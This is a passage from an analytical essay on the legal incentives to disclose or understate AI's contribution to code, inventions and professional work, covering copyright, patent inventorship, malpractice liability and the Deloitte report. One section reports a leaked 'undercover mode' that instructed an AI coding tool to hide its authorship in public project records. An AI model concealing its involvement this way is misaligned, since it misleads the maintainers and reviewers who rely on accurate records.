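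Practicing lawyers make a similar case for partial protection. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* says that human selection, arrangement, editing or refinement of AI-written code may be protectable. Avery Williams, a lawyer Jahner interviewed, expects the same when people modify AI-written code or decide how to build it into something larger. Marsha Gentner, another interviewee, applies the comparison with photographers to programmers. But on whether directing AI can amount to authorship, Susan Goldsmith told Jahner, "So far the answer seems to be no."

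An older Copyright Office practice supports Goldsmith's caution. According to KJK's guide, the Office registers HTML, the code behind web pages, only if a person wrote it. The Office treats HTML generated by a web design program as having no author, even though a person laid out the page on the screen.

Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on law and AI, applies these principles to an ordinary working session. An engineer asks Claude Code to "build a rate limiting module for the API", which caps how often other programs can send requests. Claude Code plans the work, generates five files and goes through three versions. The engineer reviews the result, runs the tests and accepts it. Evren thinks copyright probably covers modules that the engineer substantially redirected, but probably not code accepted word for word. Everything in between is unclear, and Evren knew of no court that had applied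 the human authorship requirement to a coding tool's output.

This uncertainty affects what companies say. An engineer who accepted Claude's code unchanged and an engineer who redirected Claude three times can both truthfully say "I built this module with Claude". Under current law, the engineer who redirected Claude has a reason to give details, while the one who accepted the code unchanged has a reason to leave them out.

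### What undercover mode removed

The leaked files contained a feature called "undercover mode", which many readers took as proof that Anthropic was hiding AI authorship. Programmers who contribute to a public project attach a short public description to each change. By default, Claude Code adds a line to these descriptions naming Claude as a co-author, though customers can turn this off. Undercover mode made the tool leave out that line and much else when Anthropic's own employees worked on public projects.

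WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* lists what the instructions told Claude to omit. Some items were plainly confidential, such as model code names, the version numbers of unreleased models, and the names of internal projects and chat channels. But the instructions, which included the line "Do not blow your cover," also prohibited the phrase "Claude Code" and any mention that the author was an AI.

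Most of the evidence suggests that the feature was meant to keep products secret. Tenki, a company that sells code-review software, quotes a comment Anthropic's programmers left beside the feature: "This guards against model codename leaks." According to Finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the feature existed only in Anthropic's internal version of the tool and was apparently meant to stop employees' public contributions from revealing unreleased models and projects. The developer's blog AkitaOnRails (2026) interprets it the same way. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the feature may also have let Anthropic test models or work with partners that it had not announced.

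Tenki objects that protecting code names does not require hiding an AI's involvement. That is true, since a line saying only "written with AI" would reveal no code name. But the usual co-author line names the model version, so banning all attribution is a simple way to prevent accidental leaks. None of these accounts reports that the instructions mention copyright. A company worried about its copyright would also have had little reason to hide Claude's role in other people's public projects while its executives were saying publicly that Claude wrote its main product.

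Whatever Anthropic intended, undercover mode made public records less accurate. Someone who counted Claude's contributions to open-source projects by searching for the co-author line would have missed the changes that Anthropic's employees made in this mode. The projects' maintainers could not have told from the descriptions of those changes that they were reviewing AI-written code.

### Trade secrets as a substitute

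A company that doubts its copyright can keep the code secret and rely on trade secret law instead. According to KJK's guide, trade secret protection does not depend on who authored the code. Admitting that AI wrote a program therefore does not in itself weaken the claim, so a company that relies only on secrecy has no need to overstate how much of the code its engineers wrote.

A company does have reasons to keep quiet about how it made its code. Much of what it learns about AI coding can itself be a trade secret, including its prompts, its tests, the order of the steps and the choice of model for each task. These details could help a competitor reproduce the result. Paul Keller, another lawyer in Jahner's article, says a defendant might attack a claimed secret by having an expert prompt a chatbot until it produces nearly identical code, then testify that the code was never secret in any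 useful sense. That would be easier if the company had named its model and described its prompts. Saying "AI writes 95% of our code" reveals much less, so trade secret law discourages a detailed account of the process more than a headline figure.

Secrecy also gives no protection against a competitor who lawfully reverse-engineers a product, and employees can destroy it by pasting code into a public chatbot. Williams expects some judges to be unsympathetic to a company that calls something secret after entering it into ChatGPT. The lawyers in Jahner's article recommend using AI systems that run entirely on the company's own servers, while KJK's minimum is a business subscription whose provider promises not to train on the customer's data.

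Anthropic's leak showed the weakness of relying on secrecy alone. A company that accidentally published human-written code would damage its trade secret but keep its copyright. Williams notes that copyright protection disappears if AI wrote the software. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* observes that Anthropic's trade secret and copyright claims were both in doubt, because the company had published the code itself and its leaders had implied that Claude wrote much of it.

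A company whose code was largely written by AI therefore depends most on secrecy to protect it. If the code leaks, the company also has the strongest motive to argue that people wrote it, but it will have difficulty retracting any earlier public claims about how much of the code AI wrote.

### Records and warranties

Many companies are trying to keep both kinds of protection. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. Ivy Estoesta, a lawyer at Sterne Kessler, says many companies already try to track human involvement in their software, and some of the firm's clients are writing internal rules on AI use to keep their code protectable. These reports come from lawyers and the legal press, so they show what well-advised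 companies do, which may not be typical of the industry.

Lawyers recommend keeping detailed records. Vorys suggests saving prompts, successive versions, notes from human reviewers and significant edits. Evren contrasts two descriptions of the same change. "Add rate limiting module" is no evidence of authorship, but a description saying the engineer restructured Claude's design, rejected its first approach and rewrote the error handling from scratch is useful evidence, if true.

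Such records are better for outsiders than none, but they are not a neutral measure of who did what. A company that keeps them to prove human authorship has good reason to log an engineer's twenty-minute correction and little reason to log the five hours an AI agent worked alone. *Fusion of AI and Human Talent Puts IP Protection at a Crossroad* (2026), written by lawyers at Freshfields for Bloomberg Government, advises businesses to keep people "visibly—and evidentially" involved. A business could follow this advice by giving engineers more of the creative decisions, or merely by writing down more of the decisions they already make. The complete prompt logs would help show which it had done, and an opponent could demand them in discovery.

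An inaccurate account is most likely to come out when a company is sold. Sellers normally give warranties, which are contractual statements of fact that entitle the buyer to compensation if they prove false. A standard one is that the seller owns its software. KJK advises the parties to list which tools produced the code and on what basis the seller claims to own it, and to distinguish legal rights from material that the seller only possesses. According to Evren, buyers and investors already ask about AI-written code before they will close a deal.

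The usual contracts may not transfer ownership of AI-written code. Many agreements assign all "works of authorship" to the employer or customer, and KJK warns that AI output without a human author may fall outside that phrase. A catch-all clause elsewhere in the contract probably covers the gap, though no court has tested this. AI suppliers' terms don't settle who owns the code either. In its terms for schools, for example, Anthropic assigns customers its "right, title and interest (if any)" in what the model produces. A customer who receives only whatever rights exist cannot safely promise a buyer more.

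An Arkansas statute gives ownership of AI-generated content to the person who supplied the input, or to the employer if an employee used the tool as directed. A company relying on the statute would want records showing that it directed the AI use, so it would have a reason not to hide that use. But the statute is a state law and does not create a federal copyright.

The second version of the break-even model fits warranties well, because a seller who is caught falsely warranting human authorship has to repay the extra price and perhaps some costs. With the same invented numbers, the break-even probability of discovery is again about 0.64, so compensation alone deters the seller only if discovery is more likely than not. Discovery may well be that likely, because after the sale the buyer controls the code, its history and any stored prompts, and employs many of the engineers who were there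 when the code was written.

A seller can reduce the risk by warranting only what it knows, which again favors a company that kept no records. But a buyer is better placed than a Copyright Office examiner to treat silence as a bad sign, because the buyer can demand the logs before signing and lower its offer if there are none.

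## Patents and the requirement of a human inventor

A company needs a patent rather than a copyright to stop competitors from imitating what its program does. A patent application must name the people who invented the product or process, and each inventor normally signs a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. The declaration includes a warning that a willful false statement can bring a fine or up to five years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the $2,500 fine under copyright law.

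A patent ends with numbered claims, each defining something that competitors may not make, use or sell. An author who generated three chapters of a book with AI can disclaim them and keep the copyright in the rest. But a new molecule or mechanism is often a single idea, so an applicant who admits that AI supplied it may have nothing left to patent.

### Conception and the DABUS case

American courts treat the person who conceived an invention as its inventor. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea has to be a specific solution, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Someone who only sets a goal, or only builds or tests another person's idea, hasn't conceived the invention.

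Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and researchers at the National Institutes of Health confirmed in a model system that it acted against the virus. In 1994 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the company's scientists had conceived the treatment even though they did not yet know whether it would work in people. The government researchers were not coinventors because they had only confirmed the idea.

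In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a machine-made picture for copyright, filed two patent applications that named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. One was for a food container with a fractal surface and the other for a flashing emergency light. According to R&D World, Thaler argued that he had not helped conceive either invention, and that naming himself as the inventor would have been a materially false statement to the government.

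The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused both applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusals in 2022. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the plain meaning of "inventor" in the Patent Act covers only natural persons. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented something, a word that ordinarily means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. Patent offices or courts in most other places where Thaler applied also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but South Africa granted a patent without examining the substance of the application.

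A patent has to name its true inventor, and only a person can be an inventor, so a patent on something that no person conceived is invalid no matter who is named on it. But the Federal Circuit did not decide what happens when people invent with AI's help. Thaler's applications failed because he named the AI system as the inventor. If he had named himself, the USPTO would have presumed that this was correct.

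### The 2024 and 2025 guidance

The USPTO first addressed AI-assisted inventions in detail in February 2024, when its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* required at least one person to contribute significantly to every claim. The test came from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about how much each member of a human team must do to count as an inventor. A team member's contribution to the conception must be significant relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what is already known in the field.

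The USPTO applied this test even to one person working alone with an AI system. It acknowledged that AI may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them. Giving an AI system a problem was not enough to make the user an inventor, though constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. A person could also qualify by training a system to solve a specific problem, but not by merely owning or supervising it.

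Inventors, their attorneys and others closely involved in an application owe the USPTO a duty of candor, which requires them to disclose information they know is material to whether the invention can be patented. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO gave the example of evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. It suggested that attorneys ask their clients whether and how they had used AI, and noted that examiners with a reasonable basis for doubt could demand information.

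The USPTO did not ask for a routine statement about AI, and it expected that applicants would "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship". Patent applicants therefore never had an equivalent of the "Material Excluded" field on the copyright form. An applicant whose scientists had made a significant contribution could leave AI out of the application.

The USPTO withdrew this guidance on November 28, 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they "generate ideas". The *Pannu* test now applies only among people. When one person works with AI, the question is whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary standard. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the Patent Docs blog, attribute the revision to a change of administration, since the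 case law had stayed the same. They say examiners are being told to apply it more flexibly.

The 2025 guidance does not mention the duty of candor, but that duty comes from a separate regulation, and incorrect inventorship is still a ground for rejecting a claim. An applicant who knows that nobody on the team conceived the invention should still tell the USPTO. The guidance no longer includes the example about AI, the advice to ask clients about it, or the reminder that examiners could ask too.

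Under the new guidance, a company whose scientists clearly conceived the invention can now say that a model suggested some of the ideas without inviting the examiner to weigh the model's contribution against the scientists'. But a company still loses the patent if it honestly reports that its scientists did not conceive the invention.

The revised test may even be stricter as written. Under the 2024 test, a person could qualify as an inventor by contributing significantly to an invention that AI had completed. The 2025 test requires the person to have known every feature in the claim, definitely enough that carrying out the invention took only ordinary skill. Someone who supplied half of the idea might therefore pass the 2024 test but fail the 2025 test.

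Examiners are unlikely to apply the stricter wording often, because they start by presuming that the named inventors are correct and have little reason to ask about AI. The revision therefore mostly removed occasions for applicants to disclose what AI did, and it reduced the disadvantage of disclosing mainly for applicants who had little to hide.

### DN1 under the two versions

In 2025, Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported using generative AI models to design new antibiotics without giving the models any chemical fragments to start from. The system generated nearly thirty million candidate structures and filtered them by criteria chosen in advance. The system, alone or with the researchers, then selected 22 compounds for synthesis and testing. One of them, DN1, was highly active against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many serious infections. The researchers did not know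 DN1's structure until the system produced it.

Suppose the team applied for a patent with one claim to the DN1 molecule and another to its use against staph infections. Under the 2024 guidance, setting the goal of finding an antibiotic would not have made anyone an inventor of either. The researchers would have had a better argument if they had trained the models for this problem. They could also have pointed to the tests, because the USPTO accepted that in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, conception is sometimes complete only once an experiment succeeds, and that a person who runs a successful experiment on an AI system's output might qualify as an inventor.

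How much the team would have had to disclose depends on what it said each inventor did. If it named a chemist as an inventor for designing DN1's structure, it would have had to disclose that the model had designed it. If it named the same chemist for training the model and running the tests, and those contributions were enough for inventorship, it probably would not have had to disclose anything further.

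Under the 2025 guidance, the examiner would presume that the named researchers were the inventors and would treat the models as tools. If someone challenged this, the question would be whether a researcher had ever formed a definite idea of DN1. No one had done so before the system ran, though anyone who read the output afterward knew exactly which molecule it was. The USPTO cites old cases in which inventors lawfully drew on books, conversations and other people's ideas. But learning a complete invention from someone else doesn't make a person its inventor, and a challenger would argue that the researchers had only learned of DN1 from the system's output.

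Two older disputes suggest opposite answers to whether the person who identifies an active compound is its inventor. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), MacMillan had screened compounds and was the first to confirm that a particular one was active, but he was not its inventor because Moffett had already conceived the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), no one had previously conceived the active compound, and the patent office's appeal board held that the researcher who identified it among several candidates was the inventor.

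Whether Krishnan's team is more like MacMillan or the successful researcher in *Bergendahl* depends on how the law treats the model's output. If the output counts as a prior conception, the team only confirmed it. If only people can conceive, nobody had conceived DN1 before the researchers singled it out, and they have a good claim to be its inventors. The tool theory in the 2025 guidance fits the second reading better, although a court might hesitate to credit someone with a molecule that a filter had picked.

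Patent lawyers who have compared DN1 with these cases do not say who its inventors are, because they lack the full facts and the researchers' testimony. In particular, it is unclear how much humans contributed to choosing the 22 compounds.

An accurate description of the AI system's role would be less damaging for a Castleman's disease drug than for DN1. Human researchers had identified a signaling protein called TNF as a promising target in one form of Castleman's, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes. In parallel, an AI system ranked the approved drug adalimumab, which blocks TNF, as the best candidate for treating it, and a patient who had not responded to other treatment went into long-term remission. Trying a TNF blocker was only a short step for anyone who already suspected TNF, so the researchers could more plausibly say that the idea was theirs.

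### Fortress Iron and errors that cannot be fixed

A patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct it. Under Section 256 of the Patent Act, the patent office can change the names if all the parties agree, or a court can order the change after giving "all parties concerned" notice and a chance to be heard. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the Federal Circuit considered what happens when an owner agrees that the patent omits an inventor but cannot find him.

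Fortress, a maker of fences and railings, sued Digger in 2021 over a cable railing. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), it emerged during the lawsuit that Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang had contributed to the invention. Both were employees of a Chinese company that had worked with Fortress on quality control. Fortress found Lin and added him as an inventor, but it could not locate Huang, who had left his job years earlier.

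On April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit held both patents invalid, even though Fortress had admitted its mistake and tried to correct it. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the ruling affirmed the dismissal of Fortress's lawsuit. Fortress had argued that Huang could only gain from being named. The judges replied that nobody knew whether he would gain, and that the statute entitled him to notice either way.

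Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed a month later, says the company had since found Huang and asked the patent office to add him, but the office had not yet done so. Fortress warned that the ruling gives every coinventor a "de facto kill switch", even one who has signed over all rights to an employer. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable*, an article on what the case means for AI-assisted inventions, still treats the decision as good law.

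Some patent lawyers see a risk here for companies that invent with AI. They argue that if an AI system supplied part of the conception, the patent omits a contributor. Fortress could at least look for a person, but nobody can ever add an AI system to a patent as an inventor. The error would therefore be permanent, and the patent would be invalid from the day the office granted it.

The USPTO had rejected the premise of this argument in 2024. The Patent Act requires applicants to name the individuals who invented something. An AI system is not an individual, so a list of all the human inventors is complete, and being unable to add an AI system is not an error. *Fortress Iron* doesn't contradict this, because the Federal Circuit was discussing people who had invented something together when it wrote that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all".

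The USPTO's answer seems right about missing names, but the people who are named may still not have conceived the whole invention. Suppose an engineer designs a valve, an AI system works out the control method that makes it useful, and the patent claims the combination. The engineer was the only person involved, so the list of inventors is complete, but no person conceived the whole invention. The engineer's significant contribution would have been enough in 2024, but it may not be under the ordinary conception standard.

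Courts will have to settle this, and neither version of the guidance binds them. If a company relies on the 2025 guidance to get a patent, a judge could apply a different test years later. The company therefore has a reason to say that its engineers did all of the inventing, even though patent examiners don't ask about this.

### Proving that AI conceived an invention

Courts presume that a patent is valid, so a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate it, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". IPWatchdog notes that a record too thin to show who conceived an invention is also too thin for a challenger to prove that a named inventor did not conceive it. A patent owner who sues a competitor can therefore benefit from not having kept the logs.

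A challenger may also allege inequitable conduct, which means deliberately deceiving the patent office on a material point. If the challenge succeeds, the whole patent becomes unenforceable, including any claims that people did conceive. But since *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the challenger has had to prove a specific intent to deceive and show that the office would not have allowed the claim had it known the truth.

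Missing records do not prove intent, so IPWatchdog considers inequitable conduct a smaller worry than it looks, although the allegation is easy to make and hard to get dismissed early in a case. The 2025 guidance probably also helps an accused inventor, who can say that the patent office itself had described AI as a tool. That defense would be much weaker for someone who had written to colleagues that the model came up with everything and then signed the declaration.

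The high standard of proof lowers p, the chance of exposure in the break-even calculation, because a challenger must prove the understatement as well as find signs of it. Suppose that one patent in ten ends up in court, that the challenger finds signs of AI conception in half of those cases, and that the evidence is strong enough in two-fifths of that half. Then p is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.02. If the patent is worth 100 and an honest applicant would get nothing, the sanction would have to reach 4,900 to deter a firm that cares only about money.

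These numbers are invented, and a lawsuit would be much more likely for a successful drug, because generic manufacturers routinely challenge the patents on such drugs. If a lawsuit is certain and the other two figures stay the same, p rises to 0.2 and a sanction of 400 is enough. An honest drug company also loses more than most by forgoing a patent, because it must disclose a great deal to regulators and cannot easily keep the molecule secret. The companies with the most to gain from understating AI's role are therefore also the most likely to face a determined challenger.

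Poor records can hurt a patent owner outside an infringement suit. A prospective licensee can ask for proof of who invented what and decline the deal if the owner has none. In a derivation proceeding, where one applicant accuses another of taking its invention, the accuser must file within a fixed period and prove its own conception. IPWatchdog points out that a company unable to reconstruct its development history in time loses regardless of who is right.

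Even a complete record of prompts and outputs often fails to show that a person conceived the invention, because a prompt usually states a goal and the output shows what the model produced. IPWatchdog gives the example of a prompt asking for a mechanism that resists rotation during installation. Even with a precise date and an engineer's name on it, that prompt doesn't show that the engineer had a solution in mind. Records of which options the engineer rejected, and why, are often better evidence, but companies tend to throw them away.

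The article recommends that the inventor write a dated statement describing the solution and saying plainly what AI did and did not contribute. It warns that claiming unassisted conception is worse than having no statement if the rest of the record contradicts the claim. This advice gives a careful company some reason to be accurate in its private files. But the statement would not normally become public unless the company had to produce it in a dispute.

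### Computer-made inventions under human names

Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who later represented Thaler, claimed in a 2016 law review article that the patent office had been granting patents on computer-made inventions for decades, probably without knowing it. One of his examples was a neural-network patent that Thaler obtained in 1998. Thaler named himself as the inventor, but later credited the invention to his Creativity Machine, the system in his copyright case.

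Another example came from John Koza, a computer scientist who used genetic programming, in which software generates many designs, scores them, and combines and alters the best ones over many rounds. In 2005, Koza's team received a patent for improved controllers, devices that keep a machine or process at a chosen setting. Koza told Abbott that the computer had created the whole invention and that a lawyer had advised the team to regard themselves as the inventors. If Koza remembered this correctly, legal rules clearly shaped the account of who did the work.

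There are good reasons to doubt that these machines invented anything in the legal sense. Both accounts come from people who built the systems and wanted others to appreciate what the systems could do. Koza's team also chose the problem and defined how the software should score a design, which in genetic programming determines much of the resulting design. Under the 2024 guidance, building a system to draw out a particular solution could itself have made them inventors, so Koza's lawyer may have given correct advice.

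Even if Abbott is right about both patents, two examples are too few to establish how common the practice was. But they show that the boundary between using a tool and taking credit for its work was in dispute long before generative AI.

Companies still name people as inventors when AI does much of the work. R&D World reports that the industry has been patenting AI-assisted discoveries and listing the human scientists as inventors. An early example is halicin, which was first developed as a possible diabetes drug. In 2020, researchers at MIT used a neural network to screen more than 100 million molecules and found that halicin could kill drug-resistant bacteria. The resulting patent filings list the scientists as inventors. That may well be accurate, since they directed the search and had to test the result.

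Publicity gives a different impression of who does the work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had run more than 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut costs by 40% from the previous benchmark. According to R&D World, OpenAI's announcement made GPT-5 the subject of nearly every active verb. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty pointed out that people had improved the quality of the ingredients and decided when to give the model a relevant paper.

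Nobody filed for a patent on that work. If the partners had, Shetty's list of human decisions would have been the natural basis for their application, and OpenAI's announcement would have helped anyone challenging the patent. Both descriptions could be truthful. A company that wants credit for its AI and a patent for its scientists has a reason to emphasize different parts of the same project to different audiences.

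No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to a granted patent that argued AI, rather than the named inventors, conceived the invention. That isn't strong evidence that such patents are valid. Patents take years to obtain and often several more to reach a courtroom, so courts have not had time to rule on many inventions made with the latest AI systems.

There also appear to be no figures on how many applicants tell the patent office that AI helped to conceive their inventions. Applicants have no field for saying so, and counting patents that mention AI would mostly identify inventions *about* AI. Copyright has 7,000 disclaimers to count, but for patents an outsider cannot calculate a lower bound on how often applicants have used AI to invent.

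### Naming the person who prompted the AI

R&D World reports that Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he was the person "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". This wording meets the requirement for a human inventor while disclosing AI's involvement. If other applicants could use similar wording without putting their patents at risk, they would have little reason to hide AI's contribution.

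Thaler objected that the wording gave him too large a part in the invention. "DABUS is not a prompting system," he told R&D World, adding that nobody had asked him whether the statement was correct. A legal formula that requires a human can therefore produce an inaccurate record even when it names the AI system.

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court took a related approach in June 2025, indicating that a person could be the inventor after supplying training data, shaping the AI system's processing and recognizing that the output was patentable. An American applicant could cite some of the same activities under the 2024 guidance, but the USPTO warned that merely recognizing an output's value does not necessarily make someone an inventor. A Swiss applicant therefore risks less by saying that the AI system produced the solution and a person recognized it.

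American patent procedure can remove information about an AI system's role in an invention. Some countries may allow an applicant to list an AI system as a joint inventor alongside a person. If the applicant then seeks an American patent on the same invention, the USPTO's 2025 guidance requires the American data sheet to list only the people, so an applicant who follows the rules would leave out an AI system that is credited in the foreign file.

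## Liability for errors in work done with AI

People who lose money or health because of someone else's mistake usually want to know how it happened, whereas patent examiners rarely ask how an invention came about. If a hospital overlooks a tumor or a consultant cites books that don't exist, the victim's lawyer will ask what software the staff used and whether anyone checked its output. No general rule treats a mistake as worse because AI was involved, so the incentive to understate AI's role depends on what an accurate account would reveal.

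### What the claimant has to prove

Most claims over careless work are negligence claims. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The patient doesn't have to show whether a person or a program made the original mistake. AI mostly matters to whether the doctor breached the duty, because the court asks whether a reasonably careful doctor would have relied on the software or overruled it. A log of the doctor's review helps the defense if it shows ten minutes of checking and the patient if it shows approval after four seconds.

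In a contract claim, the customer has to show that the supplier broke a promise. If the supplier promised a particular result, careful work is no defense. Many professionals promise only reasonable skill and care, so a claim against them resembles one for negligence. A contract can also forbid the use of AI or require the supplier to disclose it, and a supplier that ignores such a term is in breach even if the work is flawless. Admitting to AI use then establishes the breach, though a customer who suffered no loss may recover little.

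### How jurors react to a record of AI use

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how evidence about AI affects blame. A team led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, published it in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over bleeding in the brain that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some jurors learned how often the system made errors.

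In the brain case, a little over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share was 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when AI had found it but the radiologist had not. Among participants who learned how often the system's all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed.

These figures give a rough idea of when a hospital would prefer that jurors not hear about its AI system. Let q be the share of missed abnormalities that the system had flagged. Patients would win about 75q + 50(1 − q) percent of cases with the AI evidence and 56 percent without it. The two rates are equal when q is 0.24, so the hospital does better without the evidence if the system flags more than about a quarter of the abnormalities its radiologists miss. The records therefore become more damaging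 to the hospital as the system improves, unless the radiologists also act on its warnings.

This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of hiding the evidence. The control group read about a radiologist who had no AI, but jurors who learned that a hospital had concealed an AI warning would presumably be harsher than that group. The evidence can also be hard to remove. *Radiologist burnout*, a medical review article, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images.

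A record of AI use can also protect a doctor. Tacconelli and colleagues asked people to judge a doctor who had consulted an AI system about a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. The system recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. The study repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants.

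The 1,202 American laypeople rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if AI had recommended it and 5.03 if AI had recommended the other dose. For the nonstandard dose, the corresponding scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Whichever dose the doctor chose, the score was 0.42 points higher if AI had recommended it. Doctors' opinions matter in Germany because courts there appoint medical experts, and German doctors also thought it more reasonable to accept AI advice to give the standard dose than to reject it.

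Both experiments suggest that a record of AI agreeing with a doctor helps the doctor in a lawsuit, while a record of it disagreeing does harm. Doctors cannot know in advance which kind of record a lawsuit will involve, but afterward they have an obvious temptation to mention the software only if it agreed with them. A documented second look may reduce that temptation. In March 2026, Penn State described a follow-up study that varied how AI fitted into the radiologist's work. Nearly 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once, but only 53% faulted one who had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake.

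### Air Canada's chatbot

Some defendants would rather exaggerate AI's independence than understate its role. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said a traveler could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow requests after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

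In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's answer, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

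The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but under its reasoning a company gains nothing by blaming the AI system. The company also has little reason to pretend that a person wrote the bad advice, because it would be liable either way. Companies have a stronger incentive to misdescribe AI's role when the description affects whether they seem careful.

Because human and AI contributions to a harmful act can be hard to separate, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes holding the business as a whole liable, in some sectors without proof of fault. Businesses would then gain much less from giving an inaccurate account of who did what, but in those sectors careful businesses could no longer avoid liability by showing that they took care.

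### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the 237-page report attributed a nonexistent book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The Australian Financial Review published the story on August 22, 2025.

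Deloitte gave its fullest account in a letter dated September 2, which Australia's Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. But Deloitte's staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations. The firm confirmed that this second use had produced errors, and added that the employment department already knew what had caused them.

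The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations disputed this. In correspondence the department released, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw replied on September 8 that Deloitte had apologized for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never told her department that AI was to blame. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she demanded that it return the final payment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive confirmed the refund, which was about 22% of the contract price.

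The revised report disclosed the use of AI for the first time, but Deloitte's covering letter of September 26 did not say that AI had caused the citation errors. It said that the methodology now recorded the *agreed* tool for the technical work, and it listed the corrections to the citations separately. Someone who read only the letter could have concluded that Deloitte had used AI with permission and had made some unrelated mistakes in its footnotes. When Deloitte's chief executive apologized on October 14, Deloitte (2025) referred to failures of review and did not mention AI.

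Admitting that staff had used AI without the client's agreement and had failed to check its output was much riskier for Deloitte than admitting that they used AI at all, because unapproved and unchecked use suggested careless work and a possible breach of the government's rules for suppliers. General embarrassment about AI is unlikely to explain these omissions. Deloitte was advertising a US$3 billion investment in generative AI, and in the same week the refund became public, Anthropic announced that more than 470,000 Deloitte staff would get access to Claude. The letters don't show anyone's motive, though, and Deloitte did tell the Department of Finance the cause within two weeks of the first news story.

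The consequences went beyond the refund. amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, reported that the responsible partner was leaving and that the Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that the department replaced the report with another corrected version in February 2026.

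Australia's government also planned new contract terms that, according to the Oberon Review, would make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, and require them to be transparent about using it. A consultant who didn't disclose AI use would therefore breach the contract. In its commentary on the government's model clauses, the law firm Mallesons warns that one record-keeping duty applies only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the service, so agencies that want records afterward have to ask for a longer obligation.

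### Disclosing AI use to a court

Lawyers face the most direct disclosure rules, because some judges require them to declare AI use in their filings. According to Yeary (2026), lawyers in the Northern District of Texas must disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief, and the judge can ask which parts the AI produced. Miami-Dade's courts in Florida introduced a disclosure order on January 15, 2026, which Benjamin, in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, presents as a reminder of existing duties rather than a ban.

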